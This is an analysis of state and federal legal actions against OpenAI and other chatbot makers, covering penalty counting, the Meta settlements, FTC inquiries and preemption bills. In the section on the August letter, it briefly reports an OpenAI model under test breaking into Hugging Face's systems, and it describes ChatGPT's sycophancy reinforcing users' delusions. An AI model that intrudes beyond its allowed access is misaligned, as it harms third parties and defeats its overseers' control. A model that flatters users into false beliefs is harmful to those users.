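The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution limits penalties by forbidding excessive fines, but nobody can calculate that limit in advance. In August 2025, New York appeals judges relied on the amendment to throw out an award of roughly $500 million against Donald Trump in James's 63(12) case, and James appealed.

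### What counts as one violation

Colorado's statute partly answers the question, because it makes each consumer or transaction involved a separate violation. New York and California leave the unit to the courts, and California judges have used several:

- In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the state's highest court counted the people the company had misled, not the number of false statements each of them heard.
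- In a case against the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the judge counted days. The penalty was $6.8 million.
- In a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the judge counted marketing communications, such as brochures. After an appeal, the company owed $302 million for about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each, half the maximum rate.

A hypothetical case, which is not a forecast, shows how much the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose OpenAI misled the holders of 100,000 accounts in each state about ChatGPT's safety, publishing the claim in 40 advertisements over 180 days. Suppose also that ChatGPT gave each account ten harmful answers in that time. The table multiplies each count by each state's maximum penalty, using only one of California's two laws.

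| One violation is | Violations | New York | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement | 40 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| A day | 180 | $900,000 | $450,000 | $3.6 million |
| An account | 100,000 | $500 million | $250 million | $2 billion |
| A harmful answer | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $20 billion |

Colorado's maximum penalty per violation is eight times California's, but counting each answer as a violation, instead of each advertisement, multiplies the total by 25,000. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore care much more about what counts as a violation than about which state was suing.

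Counting people seems the most likely choice for a claim about children or sycophancy, because the harm is to a person and the number of messages is a poor measure of how severe it is. Counting accounts would only approximate the number of people, since someone may have two accounts and a child who uses ChatGPT without logging in has none. For a false advertisement, OpenAI would probably argue for counting advertisements or days, and the state for counting everyone who saw it.

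The state also has to show how many people the conduct affected. OpenAI's logs could give a fairly exact count of the people who used a feature or a model, but probably not of the parents who read a particular safety claim.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta is the template for the eight suits that states filed against OpenAI in October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Like New York, New Mexico caps penalties at $5,000 per violation. In March 2026, after a seven-week trial, a jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its platforms and engaged in unconscionable practices. MLex reported that the jury found 37,500 violations on each of the two counts and awarded the maximum for every one, which comes to $375 million for 75,000 violations.

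The jury's instructions based the count on the number of people under 18 who had used the platforms uninformed of the risks, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A teenager who opened Instagram every day would therefore count the same as one who opened it once.

The state had asked for over $2 billion, based on 208,700 teenage users. Linda Singer, a lawyer for the state, also gave the jury a calculation based on 21% of those users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*. That would come to about $438 million across both counts. The jury's figure corresponds to 18% of the users.

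The jurors did not explain the number in court, but one of them, Linda Payton, later said it was a compromise, though they chose the maximum penalty per violation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The reduction therefore came entirely from the count, and OpenAI could not rely on a jury to lower the rate.

Even the number of users was uncertain. The 37,500 people the jury counted were about a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). That implies about 150,000 teenagers in the state, far fewer than the 208,700 users the state claimed. The state may have counted some people twice because they used both Facebook and Instagram.

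New Mexico also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim that did not depend on counting violations. *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026) reported that the state asked for $953 million for a fund to support public education and behavioural health. On 6 August, after a trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the harm. He refused to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land (2026). The two awards total $942 million, so the penalty was only 40% of what Meta owes. Estimating what OpenAI might owe by multiplying violations by the maximum penalty would also leave out any such fund, as well as refunds to customers.

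Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). But the judge set no deadline for introducing the safety measures, and Meta said it would appeal (Education Week, 2026).

### The multistate settlement with Meta

The states' joint case against Meta is the closest model for the OpenAI inquiry, since it also began as a multistate investigation of a product that children use. The states announced that investigation in November 2021. Forty-two attorneys general sued in October 2023, most of them in one federal lawsuit. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled. The process took four years and nine months. At that pace, the OpenAI inquiry would end in March 2031.

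Meta's main settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, while Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The $18 billion figure in most headlines combines the two. Meta must unconditionally pay about $12.7 billion of that total over ten years, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

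Meta will owe the other $5.3 billion only if its rivals accept similar terms. YouTube and TikTok would each have to introduce age checks, a night-time block and a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, and pay a matching sum. Half of Meta's remaining payment depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's, according to VermögensZentrum's *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion* (2026). The Star's Reuters factbox also lists Snap among the companies that must change their products.

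Meta has urged YouTube and TikTok to join, arguing that teenagers who run into limits on one app move to another. The argument is plausible, but Meta would also save $5.3 billion if the two companies refused.

The guaranteed $12.7 billion is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to PBS News. Because it is split into ten equal payments over time, it is worth just under $10 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. This may be why Meta expected to record a legal expense of only $10 billion.

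The same 6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $830 million. That comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the states had spent years collecting evidence against Meta.

#### What Meta has to change

The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18. They include:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and which falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms;
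- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., and no notifications at night or during school hours unless someone changes the setting;
- a way to report harmful content, with a response to 90% of reports within six hours;
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised;
- software to detect users under 18, and measures to remove children under 13.

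The agreement also bars Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. If the auditor could report only to Meta, the states might never hear about a serious problem it found.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the day the states announced it, and the product changes are due within six months of that date (PPC Land (2026)). Most of the terms last ten years.

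Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" (PBS News). He argues that a time limit shortens a teenager's exposure without changing what the app recommends. The same criticism could apply to a daily limit on ChatGPT, since an hour with a chatbot that encourages a delusion may be more harmful than three hours with one that helps with algebra.

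#### Why both sides settled

New Mexico won about $440 per resident from Meta at trial. According to GBH (2026), Massachusetts is guaranteed $366 million under Meta's settlement and could receive $516 million. That is $51 to $73 per resident, so Meta had good reason to fear more verdicts like New Mexico's. The settlement stops nearly all the state litigation against the company, though individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits (India Currents).

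The states that settled accepted less money per resident than New Mexico was awarded, in exchange for certainty. New Mexico could lose some or all of its award on appeal, while the settling states have a signed order and will see changes within months. The settlement also pays for programmes such as after-school activities.

Internal documents gave the states much of their bargaining power against Meta. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery. The coalition therefore has little to gain from settling with OpenAI before it has read the company's files, though OpenAI may prefer to settle before a jury sees them.

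OpenAI would probably ask for a clause about its rivals too. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, has said it wants policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy). The request would be reasonable enough, because users who disliked a stricter ChatGPT could switch to another chatbot in minutes. But a settlement could not bind companies that had not agreed to it, so the states could only make some of OpenAI's obligations depend on what its rivals did.

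### A multistate inquiry that ended small

Other large inquiries have achieved much less. In 2010, Connecticut began leading a coalition of states investigating Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from unsecured Wi-Fi networks, including parts of people's emails and some passwords. The inquiry ended in March 2013, when Google agreed to pay $7 million to 38 states. The payment averaged less than $200,000 per state and equaled a little over an hour of Google's revenue.

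Google also promised to destroy the data, train its employees in privacy for at least ten years and run advertisements teaching people to secure their networks. It said it had never used the data in any product, and people had no easy way to learn whether a car had recorded them. Forty states may therefore reach a small settlement even when a company admits the basic facts. The OpenAI inquiry could end similarly if the documents show careless decisions but no clear deception, and if there is no way to identify who was harmed.

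### How the inquiry could end

The states don't have to end the inquiry together or in the same way.

| Ending | What OpenAI would have to do | What happens if it breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Nothing | There are no terms to break, but the states can reopen the inquiry |
| Written assurance | Keep its promises and usually pay something, without a lawsuit | A state can sue; in New York, a breach counts as initial proof that OpenAI broke the law |
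| Consent judgment | Obey a court order whose terms it negotiated | A judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines |
| Split between states | Obey its agreement with some states while fighting others in court | It depends on each agreement |

OpenAI would have more reason than the attorneys general to publicise a closure.

Companies like to settle through a written assurance, which New York calls an "assurance of discontinuance," because they usually admit nothing and the states file no complaint describing the alleged conduct. To get a consent judgment, the states have to file a lawsuit, often on the day they announce the deal. If the documents contain strong evidence about children, the states will probably insist on a consent judgment, as they did with Meta.

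A group this large is quite likely to split. Florida rejected the Meta deal and is preparing for its own trial. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Orlando Weekly). But a state that sues alone may still settle with the others. All eight states that sued OpenAI in October had joined the main Meta settlement in August.

### Terms that could fit ChatGPT

A settlement could require changes that a judge would be reluctant to order. Biedscheid was willing to limit teenagers' time on Meta's platforms but not to make Meta redesign its algorithms. Another judge might likewise order age checks but refuse to make OpenAI retrain ChatGPT to flatter people less, which OpenAI could still agree to do in a settlement.

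The following terms would cover most of the subjects in the subpoena. Their thresholds are illustrative, and several draw on the Meta agreement.

| Term | How to measure compliance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No new default model unless it passes a sycophancy test | An auditor runs the test with questions OpenAI hasn't seen | The model does well on single questions but flatters people in long conversations |
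| The age software mistakes no more than 5% of minors for adults | Test it on teenagers of known age, recruited independently | Teenagers use ChatGPT without logging in |
| 90% of alerts about self-harm reach a linked parent within an hour | Compare the times of the message and the alert | OpenAI flags fewer messages, so that it has fewer alerts to send |
| A default two-hour daily limit for teenagers | Check usage logs, including the heaviest users | Teenagers open a second account, or the limit cuts off someone in distress |
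| No bonuses or launch decisions based on daily use | Read launch reviews and staff performance goals | Managers use a substitute, such as user satisfaction, that rewards the same behaviour |
| No advertising based on health conversations | Clinicians review a random sample of conversations and the ads that followed | OpenAI defines "health" narrowly |
| Evidence on file for every public safety claim | An auditor compares each claim with the tests behind it | OpenAI makes only vague claims that no test could contradict |

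The sycophancy test would fill the main gap in OpenAI's checks before the April 2025 release, but it would be the hardest settlement term to write. A model that disagreed with everyone could pass but would be useless, so the test would need some questions where the user is right and others where the user is wrong. An auditor would also have to test conversations of a hundred messages or more.

The age term leaves room for argument because a test can only estimate the software's error rate. If an auditor tested 400 teenagers and the software mistook 20 of them for adults, the measured rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. The agreement would have to state in advance how many teenagers to test and what result counts as a breach. It should also limit how many adults the software can wrongly restrict, or OpenAI could meet the target by treating nearly everyone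 as a child.

A two-hour daily limit would probably affect few teenagers, but they are the ones the states should worry about most. A teenager who is talking about suicide would need to be exempt from the limit and connected to a crisis line. Some teenagers might then mention suicide just to get more time, but that would be much less harmful than ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager.

The term on bonuses and launch decisions deals most directly with the conflict between safety and growth, but an auditor would have trouble enforcing it. A manager can approve a model because users come back to it more often, then write in the launch review that users found it more helpful, which may also be true. Auditors would need both the A/B test results and the written reasons to check whether OpenAI regularly chose the version people used most over one that did better on safety tests.

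Any terms would also have to still apply as the product changes. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for a little over a year, so a ten-year agreement like Meta's could span several generations of models. A limit on how many minors receive the adult version would still make sense long after a rule about a particular model or button was out of date.

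## How other state and federal action affects the inquiry

States have taken action against other AI companies, and the coalition can reuse the legal arguments those states made. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked OpenAI for some of the same kinds of documents that New York has requested. The White House and some members of Congress want to limit state AI laws, but nothing they have done or proposed would clearly stop an investigation under a general consumer protection law.

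### Kentucky, California and the August letter

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman filed the first lawsuit by any state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). He sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker* reports. Coleman relied on Kentucky's consumer protection law and on a data protection law that had been in force for a week. The data protection claim concerns the company's alleged failure to check ages or get parents' consent, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*.

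Coleman's office linked Character.AI to the suicides of a 14-year-old from Florida and a 13-year-old from Colorado, according to the television station LEX 18. Neither child was from Kentucky, but the office said tens of thousands of Kentuckians used the service, including thousands of minors. A coalition member could similarly argue that OpenAI had misled the many ChatGPT users in its state, even if none of its residents had died.

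A month after Coleman sued, Joanna Forster, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, predicted "a kind of crescendo effect" in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. She was right, and by mid-October nine states had sued OpenAI.

Character Technologies' bankruptcy has made Kentucky's case less valuable. Bankruptcy usually doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection law, but Kentucky would have to compete with other creditors to collect any penalty it won. The claims against the founders may therefore matter more than they did in January.

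On 14 January, California opened an investigation into sexual images that people had made with xAI's chatbot Grok without the consent of those depicted. Nine days later, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to prevent such images, according to Bloomberg Law. Most of the victims were not the Grok users, who had received the images they asked for. The case is therefore of little help to states on sycophancy, but it may help them argue that an AI company is responsible for harm to people who were not using its product, such as the mother whom a ChatGPT user killed in Connecticut.

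Kansas acted alone at first. Attorney General Kris Kobach signed neither of the joint letters that other attorneys general sent to AI companies in 2025. His own letter gave companies until 30 January 2026 to explain how they would keep users safe and comply with the state's age verification law. He warned that if they had exaggerated their products' safety, "you may have to answer for it in Kansas" (Kansas Attorney General). He sued OpenAI that October.

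The states' concerns widened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. All were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly lists Alaska among the signatories instead of Arkansas.

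The letter applied consumer protection law to a new subject, the testing of a model that no consumer had bought. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her colleagues wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on data privacy and consumer protection. They did not name a statute or identify a statement that had misled anyone. They relied on public reports and listed 11 categories of material for OpenAI to preserve. Alabama's attorney general signed a subpoena 17 days later that covers many of the same subjects.

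The attorneys general also warned of an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". That wording resembles the test for a temporary injunction. Florida, one of the signatories, requested such an injunction eight weeks later.

### One campaign or several

| Action in 2026 | Target | Alleged harm or subject | Legal basis | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's lawsuit, January | Character Technologies and its founders | Sexual content and encouragement of self-harm | Consumer protection and data protection | Republican |
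| California's inquiry, January | xAI | Sexual images of people who had not consented | Probably laws on such images and on unfair business practices | Democrat |
| New York-led subpoena, June | OpenAI | Sycophancy, engagement, minors, older people and data | Probably consumer protection | Reported leaders are Democrats; full membership unknown |
| Letter, August | OpenAI | Intrusion into another company's systems | Consumer protection and data privacy | 15 Republicans |
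| Eight lawsuits, October | OpenAI | Harm to children, false safety claims and unsafe testing | Mainly consumer protection | Seven Republicans, one Democrat |

These actions look like at least two overlapping campaigns. Attorneys general of both parties have joined the first, which concerns how chatbots affect their users, especially children. The second concerns whether OpenAI can control its most powerful models. Republicans have led it so far, and they have been quicker to act than to explain how it fits consumer protection law. California's inquiry into Grok belongs to neither campaign, because it is mostly about what users do to other people with it.

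The August letter was a good guide to which states would sue. Six of the eight states that filed lawsuits in October had signed it, all except Arizona and West Virginia. Florida and Alabama, which issued a subpoena, had also signed, so eight of the 15 signatories have now sued or subpoenaed OpenAI. Thirteen of the 15 had also signed at least one of the 2025 letters about chatbots, so these offices did not simply replace one concern with another. Arkansas raised both concerns in a single complaint.

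No public evidence shows that anyone is coordinating these state and federal actions. If OpenAI settles with New York's group, Alabama's investigation might still continue, and a settlement over children's safety might leave the testing dispute open.

### The promises OpenAI made to California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have separate authority over OpenAI because it began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one misuses its assets. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so in 2025 the company needed both attorneys general to accept its reorganisation plan.

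While reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including that of a teenager in California. On 28 October 2025, they allowed the restructuring with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it.

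Delaware set out the conditions in a statement that it would not object, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main promises on safety are:

- When the business's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
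- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the business's board, though the chair can observe the business's board meetings.
- OpenAI will take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others as it develops and releases AI. This promise is in California's agreement.

The committee can stop a release even when test results are good, which addresses a weakness in how OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025. Managers overruled testers who had doubts about that update. A committee with this power could have acted on those doubts if it had known about them.

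These promises came too late to cover that update, but they cover later models. California could ask for the committee's minutes to find out whether it discussed sycophancy, the error rate of age prediction or the release of ChatGPT for Teens. If the committee never saw the relevant tests, it would have had little basis for using its power to stop a release.

To enforce the promises, California would not have to show that an advertisement misled anyone, as it might in a consumer protection case. It would have to show only that OpenAI had broken its agreement or neglected its charitable purpose. But the promises mostly cover who makes decisions and on what grounds. They set no maximum rate of harmful answers, and "safety and security" may not cover every way of encouraging people to use ChatGPT more. An executive who approved a more flattering model to increase daily use could say that this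 was a product decision that raised no safety question.

The other members of the coalition cannot enforce these promises themselves. According to one report, California belongs to the inquiry. If it does, it could bring up the promises in settlement talks, which could benefit the other members. Bonta and Jennings could also act without the coalition.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices that resembles the states' own laws, and many state courts look to FTC decisions for guidance. Two of the agency's recent inquiries cover some of the same issues as the states' investigation.

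In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children, made money from engagement, enforced age limits and used personal data. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law, though it can use what it learns to open a case. It does not appear to have published any findings from the study.

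These questions overlap heavily with the reported subjects of New York's subpoena. OpenAI had probably collected many of the answers months before June 2026, so the states could save time by asking for a copy of what it gave the FTC.

The FTC later opened its own investigation, which began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October 2026, it sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*), and a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI had told the states in June almost the same thing it now told the FTC, that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic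 over rogue AI safety incidents*).

The FTC and state investigations both cover marketing and data. Accounts of the FTC's demands don't mention sycophancy or older people, and New York issued its subpoena before the July break-in. Each investigation could find things the other misses.

#### Sharing the work

Federal law lets the FTC share documents it has obtained in an investigation with state officials who promise to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. New York and the FTC could also divide up the subjects, question witnesses together or hire the same expert. Nobody has reported such an arrangement in this case.

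Without one, OpenAI would probably hand over many of the same files twice. The second time would cost less, because finding and reviewing documents is the expensive part and the company can reuse that work. Repeated testimony is riskier for OpenAI. If an executive told the FTC that nobody had warned of a problem and later told New York that someone had, both agencies would want to know why.

The FTC and the states also have different powers. The FTC generally can't collect a penalty for a company's first breach of its general ban on deception, although it can for breaches of some specific rules, including those on children's privacy. The states can seek penalties for a first breach. If the FTC sued OpenAI under the federal children's privacy law, COPPA, no state could start its own COPPA suit over the same violations until the federal case ended, but the states could still use their own consumer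 protection laws.

State and federal investigations of the same company can end in a joint settlement. In 2019, after hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company, it agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with the FTC, another federal agency and 50 states and territories. Indiana and Massachusetts settled separately for more money per resident. A joint settlement with OpenAI could likewise leave some states pursuing their own cases.

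### Whether Washington can stop the states

#### The executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, two days after the date of the attorneys general's letter on sycophancy. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they interfere with trade between states or conflict with federal law. He also told agencies to identify burdensome state laws and consider withholding some federal money from states that passed them. The White House has directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

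An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down, but the president can only direct federal officials to ask Congress or the courts to act. The order is also aimed at laws about AI, while New York's Executive Law 63(12) applies to businesses of every kind.

Trump's order told the FTC to explain when a state law that makes an AI model change truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deception. OpenAI might try to use such a conflict as an argument against the states. The argument applies poorly to sycophancy, because requiring ChatGPT to stop endorsing false beliefs would make its answers more truthful.

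The task force would have a better chance against court orders that control OpenAI's conduct nationwide. The Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change what it lawfully does in other states. OpenAI could cite that case against Arkansas's request to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models. The case would be much less useful against a penalty for misleading people in Arkansas. No report has been found of the task force challenging New York's subpoena or any of the nine lawsuits.

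#### The bills in Congress

Eight days before New York served its subpoena, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have applied to laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

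The draft would not have blocked the June inquiry, because a law against deceptive advertising does not specifically regulate how companies develop AI. The draft also expressly exempted generally applicable laws and rules on how companies offer or use AI, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* points out.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption further after seven weeks of consultation, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version (Capitol Releases). The sponsors introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

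The new bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the publication of information about catastrophic risks, outside checks on how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. It targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

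Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a danger such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even more than 50 suicides linked to ChatGPT would not qualify if they were separate incidents. The bill also preserves generally applicable laws and laws that protect minors from AI.

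The bill could still affect what a court orders. Its ban covers state "orders" as well as laws, and it exempts generally applicable orders only if they "do not target artificial intelligence developers". A consumer protection law doesn't target AI developers, but an injunction against OpenAI arguably does. This matters little for a sycophancy test, because sycophancy isn't normally a catastrophic risk, but much more for Arkansas's demand that outside monitors approve tests of the most advanced models, which is close to the outside checks the bill reserves for the federal government.

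A settlement that required OpenAI to report safety incidents to the states could raise the same problem. OpenAI might also argue that a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in amounts to an incident-reporting requirement. That argument looks weak, because a subpoena requires OpenAI to produce existing evidence for one investigation and creates no continuing duty to report.

The bill would also let state attorneys general receive developers' audit and incident reports and help enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A state could not bring an enforcement case while the US attorney general was suing over the same violations, and a court would pause any such case the state had already started. These restrictions would apply to cases under the bill, not to state consumer protection suits.

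| Federal measure | What it would displace | Effect on a general consumer protection case |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing by itself; it tells agencies to challenge state AI laws | None directly |
| House draft, June 2026 | State laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years | Little or none |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | Little on penalties; could limit some court orders |
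| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Depends on the final wording |
| House Republicans' privacy bill | State privacy laws | Could weaken claims about data |

The Senate draft's effect on the inquiry is harder to judge. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If "AI laws" means statutes written for AI, the draft would not block the inquiry. But if Congress made the federal duty the only standard for designing a chatbot safely, OpenAI could argue that states may no longer challenge ChatGPT's design as unfair. It would be much easier for states to defend a claim that the company lied about its tests.

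The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the privacy bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. The coalition could lose some of its strongest claims about health data if the bill replaced laws like Washington's My Health My Data Act.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the main dangers of AI before the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. OpenAI therefore has little reason to delay the inquiry in the hope of help from Congress this winter, though that could change in 2027.

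### Whether fifty enforcers are too many

Critics of state action have a serious argument about democracy as well as cost. OpenAI trains its models for the whole country, so a state order to change how it develops them would affect people in every state. If a judge in Faulkner County, Arkansas, banned self-improving models, the ban would apply to research in San Francisco, where residents can't vote for Arkansas's attorney general. Florida wants to bar minors from ChatGPT, while a settlement like Meta's would let them use it for a limited time each day. OpenAI might have to follow the strictest state's rule nationwide, even if most states had considered and rejected it.

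The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar argument. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a joint article in which Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." Their co-sponsor Scott Peters said the bill would replace "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

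Attorneys general can also use settlements to make rules that no legislature has passed. In November 1998, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion and accept limits on advertising, five months after a bill with similar aims failed in the Senate. A company that can't risk dozens of trials may accept terms that a judge would not have ordered, and its customers and competitors have no vote on those terms.

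The states' best answer is that the federal government has been slower and less reliable. In September 2023, 54 attorneys general asked Congress to create a commission on AI and child exploitation. Two years later, 36 wrote to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Law. Neither party has that many attorneys general, so both groups must have been bipartisan. Opposition to preemption also crosses party lines in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling it a "non-starter". On the left, Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

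Federal enforcement can also change with the administration. In December 2025, the FTC cited the president's AI policy when it cancelled its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Ten months later, it was demanding documents from OpenAI. This willingness to investigate weakens the claim that only the states will act, but a company could reasonably hope that the FTC's priorities would change again. Waiting out dozens of separately elected or appointed attorneys general would be much harder.

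The complaint about bypassing legislatures is also weaker than it seems for consumer protection law. Legislatures banned deception in general terms because they could not predict every new way to mislead people. They can narrow those laws if they dislike the results, as New York did with its new ban on unfair practices.

Both sides are partly right, because the states are asking for different things. A company that describes its safety tests honestly can comply with fifty state bans on deception, but fifty sets of orders on how to train and release a model could conflict badly. The June subpoena raises few of the critics' concerns, because it requires OpenAI to hand over documents but not to change ChatGPT. The critics' case would be stronger if the coalition later demanded control over OpenAI's research, as Florida and Arkansas already have.
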